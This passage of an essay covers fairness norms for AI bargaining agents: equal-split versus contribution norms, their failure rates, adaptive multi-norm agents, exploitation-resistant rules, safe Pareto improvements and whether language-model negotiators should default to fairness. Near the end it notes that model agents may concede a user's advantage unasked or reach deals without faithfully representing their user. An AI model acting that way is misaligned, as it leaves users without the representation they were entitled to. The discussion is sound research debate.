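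Agents in these simulations usually cooperated with separately trained partners in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. In games like the concert game, they did slightly worse than in those games when both followed the same principle, and much worse when they followed different ones. In a more complex game, an agent sometimes mistook another agent's impartial principle for cheating and punished that agent.

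In the $100 example, suppose each side follows either equality or contribution and refuses anything less than its claim. If both follow equality, they settle at 50/50, and if both follow contribution, they settle at 80/20. If A follows equality and B follows contribution, they claim only $70 between them, so they can still agree. They get nothing only when A follows contribution and B follows equality, because A's $80 claim and B's $50 claim add up to more than $100.

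If a share p of all agents follows equality, the rest follow contribution, and they meet at random, the failure rate is p(1 − p). It is zero when everyone follows the same norm, 9% when one agent in ten follows equality, and 25% when half do. A developer who gives its own models a firm equal-split norm could therefore make failed bargains more common, even though no bargains would fail if every developer did the same.

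Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to let an agent accept several norms. Their adaptive agents switched norms when they recognized that the other side was following a different one, and punished only real cheating. Bargaining then failed only when the two agents had no acceptable norm in common. However, a flexible agent can end up with less money. If A accepts either norm and B accepts only equality, they settle at 50/50 and A gets $30 less than it would under a split by contribution.

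In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. A commenter on the post proposed a simple version, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. If B thinks A deserves $50 of $100 and A thinks B deserves $20, they get those amounts and the remaining $30 is wasted. Claiming more would reduce B's share without changing A's. A spiteful A could therefore still overclaim, and Yudkowsky's version adds a small penalty to discourage that.

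Refusing at random has a similar effect to deliberately throwing away $30, which people rarely do. If A offers $20 and keeps $80, B can accept with a probability just below 62.5%. A then expects slightly less than $50 and would have done better to offer an equal split. B expects only about $12.50, so resisting exploitation is expensive for B when A sincerely believes in splitting by contribution.

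Later work looks for ways to improve bargaining that don't require agreement about fairness. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing the other's commitment. They could keep those demands but agree in advance on a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a fallback that leaves each side no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the $100 example, A would get $50 and B would get $20, the same as under the commenter's rule.

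Agents may demand more once failing to agree does little harm. DiGiovanni therefore considers conditions that require an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Checking this requires knowing how the agent would have bargained otherwise, which is hard to establish for a language model answering a prompt.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that the two sides may not agree on a compromise beforehand. If each expects the other to yield, a split of $65 and $35 looks like a loss to both. Their solution is a substitute game with the same strategic structure and better payoffs. In one example, two drivers head toward each other, and the substitute game changes each payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5. Each driver's payoff from a crash is then −2 instead of −9, nobody does worse in any outcome, and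 neither has a reason to drive differently.

That method needs some unused gain. In the $100 example, the splits 80/20 and 50/50 already use the whole sum, so neither side can get more without the other getting less. If a formula of this kind leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, including the zero for failure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by adding an outside party who buys a contract tied to the outcome, much like an insurer.

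### The case against a strong fairness default

Tougher bargainers can exploit a model that always aims for a fair result. For example, the early agents that He et al. trained for fairness got less than half when they haggled with people. Defenders reply that a fairness norm should include refusing unfair offers, as Yudkowsky's rule does. *Cooperative Oracles* develops that rule mathematically by giving each player a set of outcomes that it does not count as exploitation. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) offers some support. In its negotiations between language models, stronger misalignment led to more correction, and agents pushed one another toward better allocations.

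A norm about prices still would not cover a contract's other terms. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) describes a test in which a scripted buyer offers the full asking price but slips in an extreme condition, such as a right to refunds for a century. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes that training cannot reliably make bargaining fair, and that a separate mechanism should enforce the limits while the system runs. The evidence it cites is mixed, since in one study a better training sequence restored nearly equal outcomes. A separate check on the final contract would be sensible either way, and is compatible with adding a norm to the training data.

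Another objection to a fairness norm is that an agent should serve its user. Liang and Xu found that model buyers got about half the gain even when facing a strong seller, where theory gives the buyer only 13–20%. The seller's user therefore got $30–37 less of every $100 of gain than theory predicts. Defenders of the norm can reply that hard bargaining risks losing the deal, since demanding $80 is better than a certain $50 only if the demand succeeds more than 62.5% of the time. They can also cite Niszczota and Antoniou's finding that people disapprove of a model that takes too much for its user.

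Neither argument justifies giving away a strong seller's advantage without asking the seller. Users can override a default, and the model could tell its user when it expects an equal split to cost them money. Developers would also need to check whether the model follows the user's choice, because an agent can reach an agreement without representing its user faithfully, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out.

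The remaining worry is that a few developers would spread one culture's norm to everyone. Average ultimatum offers differ widely between small-scale societies, and a model used worldwide could put pressure on local customs. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes approaches that treat democratic values as fixed parameters, because norms keep changing as people take part in them. Defenders of a chosen norm can answer that current models already have defaults, which come partly from training text that is mostly English, so leaving the data alone is not neutral. They can also follow Stastny and colleagues and train models to recognize several norms. This would require having people from the societies concerned write the documents, and testing whether those people consider the resulting offers fair.
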